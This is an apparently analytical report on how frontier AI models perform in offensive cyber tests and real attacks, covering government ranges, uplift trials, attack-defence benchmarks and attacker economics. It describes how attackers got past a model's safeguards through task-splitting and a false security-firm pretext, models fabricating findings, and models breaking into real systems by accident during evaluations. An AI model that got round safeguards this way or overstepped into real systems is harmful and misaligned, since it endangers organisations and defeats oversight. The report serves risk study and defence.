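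The 2026 Annual Review makes a similar argument. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. Horne attributed the rise to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, not to new kinds of attack. The review's summary of its AI chapter, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise says AI probably won't change what hostile groups want, only how quickly and widely they can pursue it.

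As evidence, Horne said defenders were finding far more flaws. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that, a few days earlier, governments and companies had rushed to update websites after AI helped discover two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites. Users who install these repairs promptly benefit, but a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and ExploitBench has shown that models can sometimes turn that information into a working exploit.

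The government has also started running frontier models on its own networks. It planned a four-week trial called Project DROMOS, then extended it to live systems. Martin reports that the trial found hundreds of potential security problems there, some of them critical. Unlike simulated ranges, such trials show which weaknesses models can find in real organisations. The results would be more useful if the NCSC published how many of the potential problems were real and how many an intruder could have exploited.

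On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the post says any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

That claim doesn't depend on Zero Energy closely resembling a real company. Suppose that in 2025 a firm kept an old server running because only a skilled attacker with days to spare could have used it to reach anything valuable. AI has made that kind of skill much easier to obtain, so the firm needs to reconsider the server even if its network is better defended than AISI's simulated one. If anything, the cut-off is too generous, because an analysis from March 2026 also predates the first model to finish The Last Ones.

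The post is less precise about how many organisations are at risk. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as calling it "possible – perhaps likely" that some British companies' networks would be compromised by the newest models, especially at companies that don't meet the government's Cyber Essentials or Cyber Assessment Framework standards. "Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, and the post gives no figure for the share of networks at risk. The NCSC would need a survey of real networks to estimate that share, because AISI's results cover only a single network.

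According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asks organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be on the internet and to repair the rest within hours instead of days. It also advises owners of internet-facing systems that can't be scanned, updated or monitored to plan to remove them and, until then, to assume that an intruder may already be inside. Faster attacks have made the NCSC's advice more urgent, and the shorter repair time is one of the few changes they have made to its content.

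### Warnings from other governments

New Zealand's NCSC expects frontier models to change the threat to organisations considerably. Its report, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, relies on results from a developer, Anthropic, which states that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. CAISI has since independently confirmed part of Anthropic's claim, since Mythos Preview had the best score in its July report on ExploitBench. But that test gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't check whether the model can discover new ones.

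In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the UK, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which said they expected frontier models to exceed what the industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence within months. The NCSC usually gives much longer timescales. That month, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported Horne's prediction that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The two statements are compatible if models gain the ability in months and attackers take another year or two to make full use of it.

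When five agencies sign a statement, they aren't reporting five separate findings. AISI and CAISI test models themselves, and the UK's NCSC also reviews the design of some of AISI's ranges. An agency that relies on those results or on a developer's account adds its own judgement of what they mean for its country, but not another measurement. If AISI had made a serious mistake on The Last Ones, several governments could have repeated it.

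Evidence from real attacks is more independent. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, the framework the NCSC saw most often in November. Attackers reportedly used the same software to compromise the European Commission in October. These reports show that people are using AI agents against real organisations, but not how much of each attack the agent carried out. Australia's November guidance on testing environments instead covers how evaluators should keep their tests from harming anyone.

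### Do the warnings go too far, or come too late?

The NCSC's own figures don't show AI causing a surge in incidents. The agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin, compared with 204 in its review of the year before, though it may have classified incidents differently. When Horne predicted an unprecedented rise in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws coming to light.

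The methods were also familiar. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. All four are ways of gaining initial access, which AISI gives the model on The Last Ones. The laboratory results therefore provide the least evidence about the stage where most defenders could stop an attack early. Officials who cite completed attacks in these tests as a reason for every organisation to act go beyond what AISI measured.

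Agencies also have an incentive to warn too much, because people remember an attack nobody predicted more than a false alarm. Horne's speech followed a budget that, as O'Sullivan reports, included £60 million for AI agents to defend national networks and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across the economy. The warnings may still be right, but this is a reason to look for evidence beyond the agencies' own statements.

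On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The Annual Review's figures stop at the end of August, so they don't cover this period. A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean more attacks in total, since some attackers may be using AI for what they used to do by hand.

Martin reports that the attacks so far are noisy and exploit no new weaknesses, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all of them. Unprepared organisations are therefore exposed to attackers who can now search faster and at lower cost, as the NCSC warned, even if a sceptic could take Martin's findings as proof that the danger is modest.

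The argument that warnings come too late is strongest for the Assessments. Eighteen months passed between the second and the third. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 14-fold in that time. A document written to remain useful for two years can't keep up with that growth. The NCSC published the November assessment a week before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and by 1 December it was telling organisations to reassess their risks. Shorter updates after each major test would be more useful than longer-range forecasts.

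According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May. Even companies that acted on the December warning would have little time to prepare. They can disconnect an unnecessary server in an afternoon, but replacing an old system that runs a factory or a hospital often takes years.

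Earlier warnings might not have helped much, though. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that auditors later found that many of the weaknesses involved had been known since 2021–22 and never fixed. Such specific knowledge is far more useful than a national forecast, but the council still didn't act on it in time. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying in 2025 that companies know how to build secure products but don't have enough commercial reason to.

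New legal duties may achieve more than more strongly worded warnings. The government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require regulated organisations to report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours. Those reports could also improve the evidence for forecasts, particularly if they recorded whether an AI agent took part and how far it got without human help.

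The NCSC's statements on whether AI favours defenders also need to be read with their timeframes in mind. The Annual Review repeats the March post's argument that defenders have a structural advantage. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right, but Chismon's is more relevant to an organisation planning for 2027.

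If the warnings turn out to be exaggerated, following them will have cost fairly little. Constantin reports a government estimate that malicious cyber activity already costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, mostly through weaknesses that the recommended measures would reduce whether or not the attacker uses AI. Replacing expensive equipment early is a harder decision, because a company needs to know how likely an attack on its own kind of network is, and it cannot yet learn this from the Assessments or AISI's ranges.

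## Tests with human attackers, defended networks and live systems

AISI's ranges don't test how much AI helps a human attacker, what happens when a defender responds, or what models find in an organisation's own systems. Other studies cover these questions, but most are smaller or less well documented than AISI's tests, and companies that sell security services ran some of them. In July, David Slater of the security firm Armadin said evaluators were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

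### People with and without AI help

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI help than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It had 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Half of the participants could use AI. Participants attempted three end-to-end attack chains, which covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI models, all from 2025, included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

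Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The estimated effects of AI on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large uplift, so its result doesn't show that there was none. If half the participants were novices, about 39 of them would have had AI and 39 would not. If AI raised the novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 18-point gain, RAND would have needed about 115 novices in each group, or 230 in total, which is more people than took part in the whole trial.

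Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but did not help equally at every stage. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. They could also be underestimates, because AI may have lowered its group's average speed by helping slower people finish who would otherwise have given up.

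Participants using AI also had to deal with safeguards, which are usually disabled when AISI tests models alone. Half of these participants had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND's results went out of date quickly. In June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

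The newer models were more capable, but the change from chatbot to agent probably mattered too. A novice using a chatbot can fail at understanding its advice, typing in the commands or reporting what went wrong, all of which an agent handles itself. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for technically skilled people in 2025.

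This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it on novices. They ran the agent themselves, against targets that had no defenders. They also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low. Reused progress can't explain the whole result, though, since some model had to make that progress first.

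### AgentCyberRange

Other researchers can't download The Last Ones to check AISI's results. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an open alternative, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. One part has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including 18 that were not publicly known. The other has eight simulated company networks, with 156 machines in total, and tests "post-exploitation", or extending an intrusion from one machine to the rest of a network. The agent gets only the address of an entry point, so it also has to break in, a stage that The Last Ones skips.

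GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems tested, exploiting 16.1% of the web flaws and completing 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. Concrete hints, such as which web pages had flaws or which weaknesses the machines had, raised these scores to 33.0% and 46.3%. The post-exploitation percentages are consistent with 41 tasks, which would mean the hints raised the number completed from 13 to 19.

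These scores measure something different from AISI's, so a low score here is consistent with the model having finished The Last Ones. AISI counts how many attempts reach a goal, while Liu and colleagues measure how much the agent found or took over out of everything it could have. An attacker may need only one flaw. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 28% of the web flaws, but it found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. Some of these flaws would not let an intruder into a network, because they only expose data or affect other users of the site.

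Liu and colleagues also set tighter budgets, allowing 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, with a two-hour limit on both. GPT-5.5 used an average of about 37 million tokens per network, compared with AISI's limit of 100 million on The Last Ones.

Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys, and agents wasted many steps on them. They also missed clues on machines they had taken over. In one network, agents broke into the company's internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed to go further. None of the six systems solved that task, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing.

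Because of its safeguards, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its runs on the networks, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score.

Some of the networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them) or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues did not run the same networks with and without these defences, so the scores don't show how much the defences helped. They also left out Windows domains, which are central to Zero Energy, as well as phishing and cloud permissions.

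### Booz Allen's test of 18 models

In August, the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ranked 18 US and Chinese models by how far they got through an attack on a company-style network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In one, the model started with a login, such as a stolen employee password. In the other, it had to break in from outside without a login. Each model sent commands directly to an attacking computer, with no predefined set of tools or extra scaffold.

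Booz Allen scored the models from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, and checked these against the record of each model's actions. This prevents unsupported claims of success from counting. The scoring also shows that the attacks left traces, although a scorer who knows an attack is under way can find them much more easily than a security team searching a day's ordinary activity.

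All but one of the models got into the network, and about two-thirds did so reliably without a login. These results are some of the best evidence on initial access, which AISI's ranges have barely tested. Four models took control of the whole network at least once, but only Claude Mythos did so on every attempt that began with a login. It was also the only model to take control of the whole network from outside.

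These results are hard to generalise because Booz Allen doesn't publish the number of attempts or describe the network's weaknesses. It calls the network "defended" without saying whether anything responded to the intruder or the sensors only recorded it. Some of its conclusions also go beyond its scores. It found "no substantial differentiation" between US and Chinese models, yet the best US model scored 86 for progress through the attack and the best Chinese model scored 47.

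The ranking is a poor guide to what an attacker could do because the models were tested without a scaffold. When Booz Allen gave a Claude Sonnet model software designed for attacks, the model performed comparably to Claude Mythos. The version of a model also matters. OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out.

In August, Booz Allen predicted that within six months most models would be able to complete a whole attack. By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the ranking to 30 models and put three at that level, still far from most. One of them, Claude Opus 5, took full control on every attempt, with and without a login. The best score among Chinese models had risen rapidly, from 47 to 70.

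Booz Allen also says that "counter-AI playbooks", which include deceiving the attacking model, reduced attackers' success by more than 95%. It doesn't give the success rate without the playbooks or the number of trials, so the figure is little use for predicting how well the playbooks would work elsewhere. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security technology to the US government and it urges the government in the report to speed up AI-based attack and defence and to require tests of critical infrastructure.

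### Attacks against AI defenders

CyberArena, a contest between AI agents, provides more detailed figures on what a defender can do. Researchers from 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions designed the contest, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports on it in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). Two agents each run a set of services and attack the other's. A match has three 20-minute rounds. Each round has new flags to capture, and repairs carry over to the next. Agents lose points if their services stop working properly, so they can't win by switching everything off.

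The researchers took 30 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved when the target was undefended. Against an opponent that was repairing its flaws, the three models' capture rates in the third round were 52%, 37% and 35%.

Defence probably caused much of this drop, but not all of it. The models had two tries at each undefended task, and the researchers chose these tasks because all three models had succeeded at them. Some of those successes would have been lucky, so the success rates would probably have fallen somewhat if the tasks were repeated, even without a defender. The models also had to defend their own services during the matches, which left less time for attacking.

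Speed made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to its first repair was 2.3 minutes, while the other models' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as GPT-5.6 Sol and two variants of it, but waited to install all three repairs together. It installed them after almost 19 minutes, but GPT-5.6 Sol had captured the flag in the first minute. Few companies could safely change a live service as quickly as either model did, because they need to check that a repair won't break something else.

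Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 played both the attacker and the defender in these results:

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine only | Defence of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Larger, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
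| Enterprise | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours | Not tested | 6 of 13 in 12.2 hours |
| Two linked organisations | All machines, over about 48 hours | Not tested | 0 of 15 in 6.9 hours |

Protecting a single machine barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use others with the same weakness. A single defender controlling all 30 machines stopped the attack completely and cost only $1.31 to run, but it did so with firewall rules that made every server unreachable. In a real company, those rules would also keep out customers and staff. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not penalise this, though CyberArena's designers did.

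The attacker and the defender each won once on the more complex networks. On the enterprise network, the defender changed the staff passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in its logs and took over the domain. The defender still roughly tripled the time the attack took. If a human security team had a 10% chance of stopping the attacker each hour, the delay alone would reduce the attacker's chance of finishing from 64% to 28%.

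On the network of two linked organisations, the defender spotted the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. A smaller model, alias2-mini, also kept the attacker out of this network, but mostly because the network already had good passwords and other protections. alias2-mini had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own computer. On the enterprise network, it locked itself out, and the attacker took control of 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

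Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only one defended run for each combination of network and defending model, so another run could have had the opposite result. Their defenders had a 30-minute head start on the two complex networks, along with administrator passwords and a full description of the network. A real company has those passwords and much longer to prepare, but it seldom knows an attack is about to begin. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini, or for a company that sells cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI defenders work and that static ranges are no longer enough.

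These attackers were often easy to notice. The attack on the network of two linked organisations generated more than 4,000 security alerts in the 32 minutes before the defender responded. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that attacks by AI agents will be much harder to detect than traditional ones, but tests by Irregular suggest that this had not happened by September. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% success in the firm's end-to-end attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same for evading detection.

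### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested models on a staging copy of its own researchers' platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the live version but contained no real data. AISI assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and asked whether a model could use it to reach other people's work.

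One model found a way to do so for less than £150 in tokens. It had to chain five steps together, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. The cost was close to the roughly £130 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, but this target was a system AISI had built for its own work. The live platform had the same weakness, which AISI has since fixed.

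The £150 doesn't include staff time. AISI tried three methods: having a model read the source code, letting an agent probe the system alone, and having a security researcher direct the model and approve each action. Reading the code was the easiest to set up but took the most human time overall, because the model exaggerated many problems and experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered. Both other methods found the five-step route.

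False alarms are therefore a considerable burden for a company checking its own systems. They may matter less to an attacker, who can discard a failed idea as long as testing it doesn't alert anyone. But an outside attacker might lack the legitimate access that AISI gave its models and the private source code that it let some of them read.

The exercise covered one platform, and AISI doesn't say how often each model succeeded, so the results don't give a success rate for cloud systems in general. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a larger network, a university's 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed nine out of ten human testers.

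AISI monitored the platform with two systems. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' permissions and unexpected network traffic. A company with only the basic system could therefore have received no alerts during a similar intrusion.

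## What the test results imply about real attacks

The government tests differ in so many ways that comparing their headline numbers can mislead. The table shows the main results, on the assumption that AISI ran its spring tests with the developers' cyber filters turned off, as was its standard practice.

| Model and date (2026) | Target | Starting access | Defenders | Safeguards | Complete attacks | Cost and its basis |
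|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | The Last Ones (weak security) | Foothold in the network | None | Off | 0 of 10 | £65 per attempt |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | Foothold | None | Off | 3 of 10 | No official figure |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | Foothold | None | Off | 3 of 10 | No official figure |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | Foothold | None | Off | 6 of 10 | No official figure |
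| Newer Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower (industrial plant) | Foothold | None | Off | 3 of 10 | No official figure |
| Kimi K3, July | The Last Ones | Foothold | None | The model's own, which didn't stop it | 1 of 10 | No official figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Zero Energy (hardened) | No login, but a router fault exposed internal services | Automatic protection, nobody responding | Off | 11 of 11 completed | $429, median per solve |
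| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Zero Energy | As for GPT-6 Astra | As for GPT-6 Astra | Off | 12 of 12 | $168, median per solve |

### Why £65 and $168 are not a price trend

The £65 spent in March, about $85 at $1.30 to the pound, was for a failed attempt on a weak network. The $168 spent in December was for a completed attack on a hardened network by a different model. Because of these differences, the two figures are poor evidence that the price of an AI attack doubled. They are equally poor evidence that a completed attack went from being unavailable at any price to costing $168, even though no March attempt succeeded.

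The £65 probably covered 100 million tokens, at about 85 cents per million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, which works out at about $2.30 per million. The better model did much more with fewer tokens, though each token cost more.

Cost per success is a fairer comparison, although the March figure is only a minimum. Ten failures suggest that Opus 4.6's success rate was below about 26%, so a success would probably have cost at least £250 ($325). GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success was $168, about half as much, on a much harder network. The cost of a completed attack has almost certainly fallen, but AISI would have to run both models on the same network to measure by how much.

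The median cost per solve on the Zero Energy range fell 61%, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the only figures that come close to a price trend, but both models come from one developer, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes on another AISI range cost only about $42 each.

### From capability to harm

A test result translates into damage to a real organisation only if several conditions hold. A model must be able to carry out the attack, an attacker must be able to get that model, and the attack must work on a defended target. The attacker must also gain enough to make the attack worthwhile, and somebody must suffer harm. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold.

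The conditions least certain to be met therefore have the most effect on an attack's overall probability of success. Once inside, GPT-6.2 Astra takes over Zero Energy at least 78% of the time, at 95% confidence. Raising that rate to 100% would multiply the overall probability by at most 1.28. If the attack had a 10% chance of getting past a security team, raising that chance to 20% would double the overall probability.

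The tests give strong evidence that a model can carry out an attack when it starts with a foothold inside the network. Several models have finished The Last Ones, and two have finished Zero Energy in every run that was not cut short. The evidence that a model can get in from outside is much weaker.

Whether an attacker can get such a model depends on the attack they want to carry out. UK AISI says the models it tested in July are not commercially available in the configurations it used. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. An attacker who wants to take over a network like The Last Ones can avoid these obstacles by using an open-weight model. No open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy, so an attacker attempting something similar would, for now, need to defeat OpenAI's safeguards or steal an approved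 user's account.

The government tests provide the least evidence about defended targets, because nobody responded to the intruder in any of them. Some evidence comes from live systems that models reached by accident. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. However, the models didn't have to overcome strong defences to get in.

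No government test measured what an attacker would gain or how much a victim would be harmed. Counting only profitable attacks would miss some of the danger, because an attack can do harm even if the attacker gains nothing. A ransomware gang that never receives its ransom may still have shut down a hospital's computers, and Mythos 5 could have harmed the users of a software project in July without any criminal profiting.

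### What stays expensive when computing is cheap

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues published a framework for identifying which stages of an attack AI makes easier. They consider the time, effort and specialist knowledge an attack requires, and the difficulty of repeating it on many targets. They propose tracking changes in these factors across a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that includes phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. This resembles how economists measure inflation by following the price of a fixed basket of goods, except that the set of attacks would change as attackers adapt.

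Rodriguez and colleagues choose the attacks using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident reports and expert advice. They then look for the bottleneck stages and design tests for them. A test could compare how quickly and how often people complete a stage with and without a model's help. Finally, they combine the reductions in effort into a "cost differential score", which can give more weight to common or critical attacks. A model that makes one rare stage almost effortless may score lower than one that makes every phishing campaign slightly easier.

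One of the main sources for the basket covers only the use of Google's Gemini by state-linked groups that Google had already identified, so it misses attackers who used other models or whom Google didn't recognise.

Applied to the results of 2026, the framework suggests that the cost of moving through a network has collapsed, while several other costs have not:

| Stage | Evidence that AI makes it cheaper | What remains expensive |
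|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | The NCSC says that AI agents search faster and more thoroughly than people | Judging which victims have something worth taking |
| Initial access | Most of the models that Booz Allen tested got in from outside, but AISI has barely tested this stage | Stolen logins, and deceiving employees |
| Moving through the network | The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Little besides computing |
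| Avoiding detection | GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests | Untraceable servers, patience and skill |
| Profiting from the access | Google recorded attackers using AI to find sensitive files among large amounts of data | Negotiating ransoms and laundering money |

A large drop in the cost of one stage of an attack may have little effect on the total if the other stages don't get cheaper. Suppose an intrusion used to cost a criminal $5,000, including $1,300 for 20 hours of skilled work. Replacing that work with a $168 AI run would reduce the total to $3,868, a saving of 23%. Even if the run were free, the saving would be only 26%.

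For a criminal who could already hire an expert, AI cuts the cost of the attack from $5,000 to $3,868. But Rodriguez and colleagues note that some stages have been "insurmountable" for less sophisticated attackers, who couldn't have carried out the attack at any price. They can now do it for $3,868. AI may therefore increase the number of attackers much more than it reduces each one's costs. GCHQ partly agrees. It told BCS that AI can enable more people to attempt attacks, but that "human capability still matters" and that AI makes attackers faster without necessarily making them smarter.

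### When an attack pays

An attack pays on average when the probability of success, *p*, multiplied by the gain, *G*, exceeds the cost, *c*:

*p* × *G* > *c*.

If an attempt costs $168 and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of about 1.7% ($168 ÷ $10,000). Attempts on 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. At a 2% success rate, 20 successes would bring in $200,000, for a profit of $32,000. At 1%, the attacker would lose $68,000.

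Cheaper attempts also make smaller victims worth attacking. At a 5% success rate, an attacker using the model at $168 per attempt must gain at least $3,360 from each success to break even. With a human who costs $1,300 per attempt, the attacker would need $26,000 at the same success rate. Companies that would yield between $3,360 and $26,000 would therefore become profitable targets. Many small businesses could be in that range.

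These calculations leave out everything except computing. Let *a* be the other costs of each attempt, *f* the share of the gain that the attacker loses while turning it into usable money, *q* the chance per attempt of being caught, and *L* the loss if that happens. The attack then pays when

*p* × (1 − *f*) × *G* > *c* + *a* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose each attempt needs a stolen login that costs $650, and launderers take 30% of the proceeds. Suppose also that each attempt carries a one in 1,000 chance of arrest, which the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the break-even rate rises:

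| Costs included | Calculation | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $168 ÷ $10,000 | 1.7% |
| Computing and a login | $818 ÷ $10,000 | 8.2% |
| The same, after laundering | $818 ÷ $7,000 | 11.7% |
| The same, with the risk of arrest | $1,318 ÷ $7,000 | 18.8% |

With all these costs included, free computing would lower the break-even rate only from 18.8% to 16.4%. A model that could get in without a stolen login would lower it to 9.5%. This is one reason defenders would learn more from tests of initial access than from another fall in token prices.

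The risk of arrest also limits how many attacks a criminal can attempt. If each attempt carries a one in 1,000 chance of arrest, someone who attacks 1,000 companies has a 63% chance of being arrested at least once. But police can seldom arrest criminals in a country that protects them, so their break-even rate stays nearer 11.7%. A spy agency may value a rival's research at millions of dollars, so it can accept high costs and very low odds of success. It is more likely to worry about exposing its methods.

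A sensible attacker would scan companies first and spend the full $168 only on the promising ones. Suppose a $5 scan of each of the 1,000 companies identifies 50 promising ones, including all 20 that a full attack would succeed against. The attacker spends $5,000 on scans and another $163 on each of the 50, for a total of $13,150. That is about $660 per success, compared with $8,400 without scanning first. Real scans would miss some weak companies and flag some strong ones, but even an unreliable scan could save a lot of money. Scanning first also saves money on logins if the attacker buys them only for promising victims.

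Success rates on AISI's ranges can't serve as *p* in these formulas. For an attacker, *p* is the share of real, defended networks the model could take over, and nobody has published that figure.

### Attacks on record

The best-documented attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

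Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, so there is good evidence that an AI agent did most of the hands-on work, although outsiders cannot verify the estimated percentage. The percentage is weaker evidence of how much skill the attackers still needed, because choosing the targets and deciding when to use stolen logins may take up a small share of the work but require much of the expertise. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented login details, so somebody had to check its results.

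The campaign is nonetheless direct evidence that attackers can get past a commercial model's safeguards. These attackers did so by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The campaign also shows why a model's score on a test it completes alone can understate how useful it is to attackers. It took place months before any model had finished The Last Ones, but weaker models could already break into real organisations when people made the main decisions.

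Google's 2026 case concerns one stage of an attack. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Exploit development is one of the labor-intensive stages that Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to make easier, since finding such a flaw can take experts months. The description establishes that AI helped to create the exploit, but not that it chose the victims or ran the campaign, so the case isn't evidence of an end-to-end attack by a model.

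The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, covers more ordinary attacks, in several sectors, in which attackers used AI agents. According to Martin, the agency said that the agents gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster than people and learned from their failures immediately, and they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The post shows that agents are taking part in real intrusions, but not how many they completed without human help.

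The accidental intrusions during tests show that models can break into some real organisations without a person guiding them. OpenAI has said that one of its earlier models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents can't be used to calculate a success rate, because only successful intrusions came to light.

### The case that the tests overstate the risk

AISI's results come from a handful of networks, and the models had help that a real attacker might not get. The models started with a foothold in the network or, on Zero Energy, got the equivalent from a faulty router. The developers' filters were off, nobody was monitoring for attacks, and the ranges before Zero Energy had a deliberately built attack path. Removing any one of these advantages could lower the success rate considerably. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems,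 although Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

Planted weaknesses in particular may exaggerate what models can do. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which models scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This would be strong evidence if Booz Allen's account were consistent, but the paragraph of its report that gives the zero scores also says that Anthropic's models spotted the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it.

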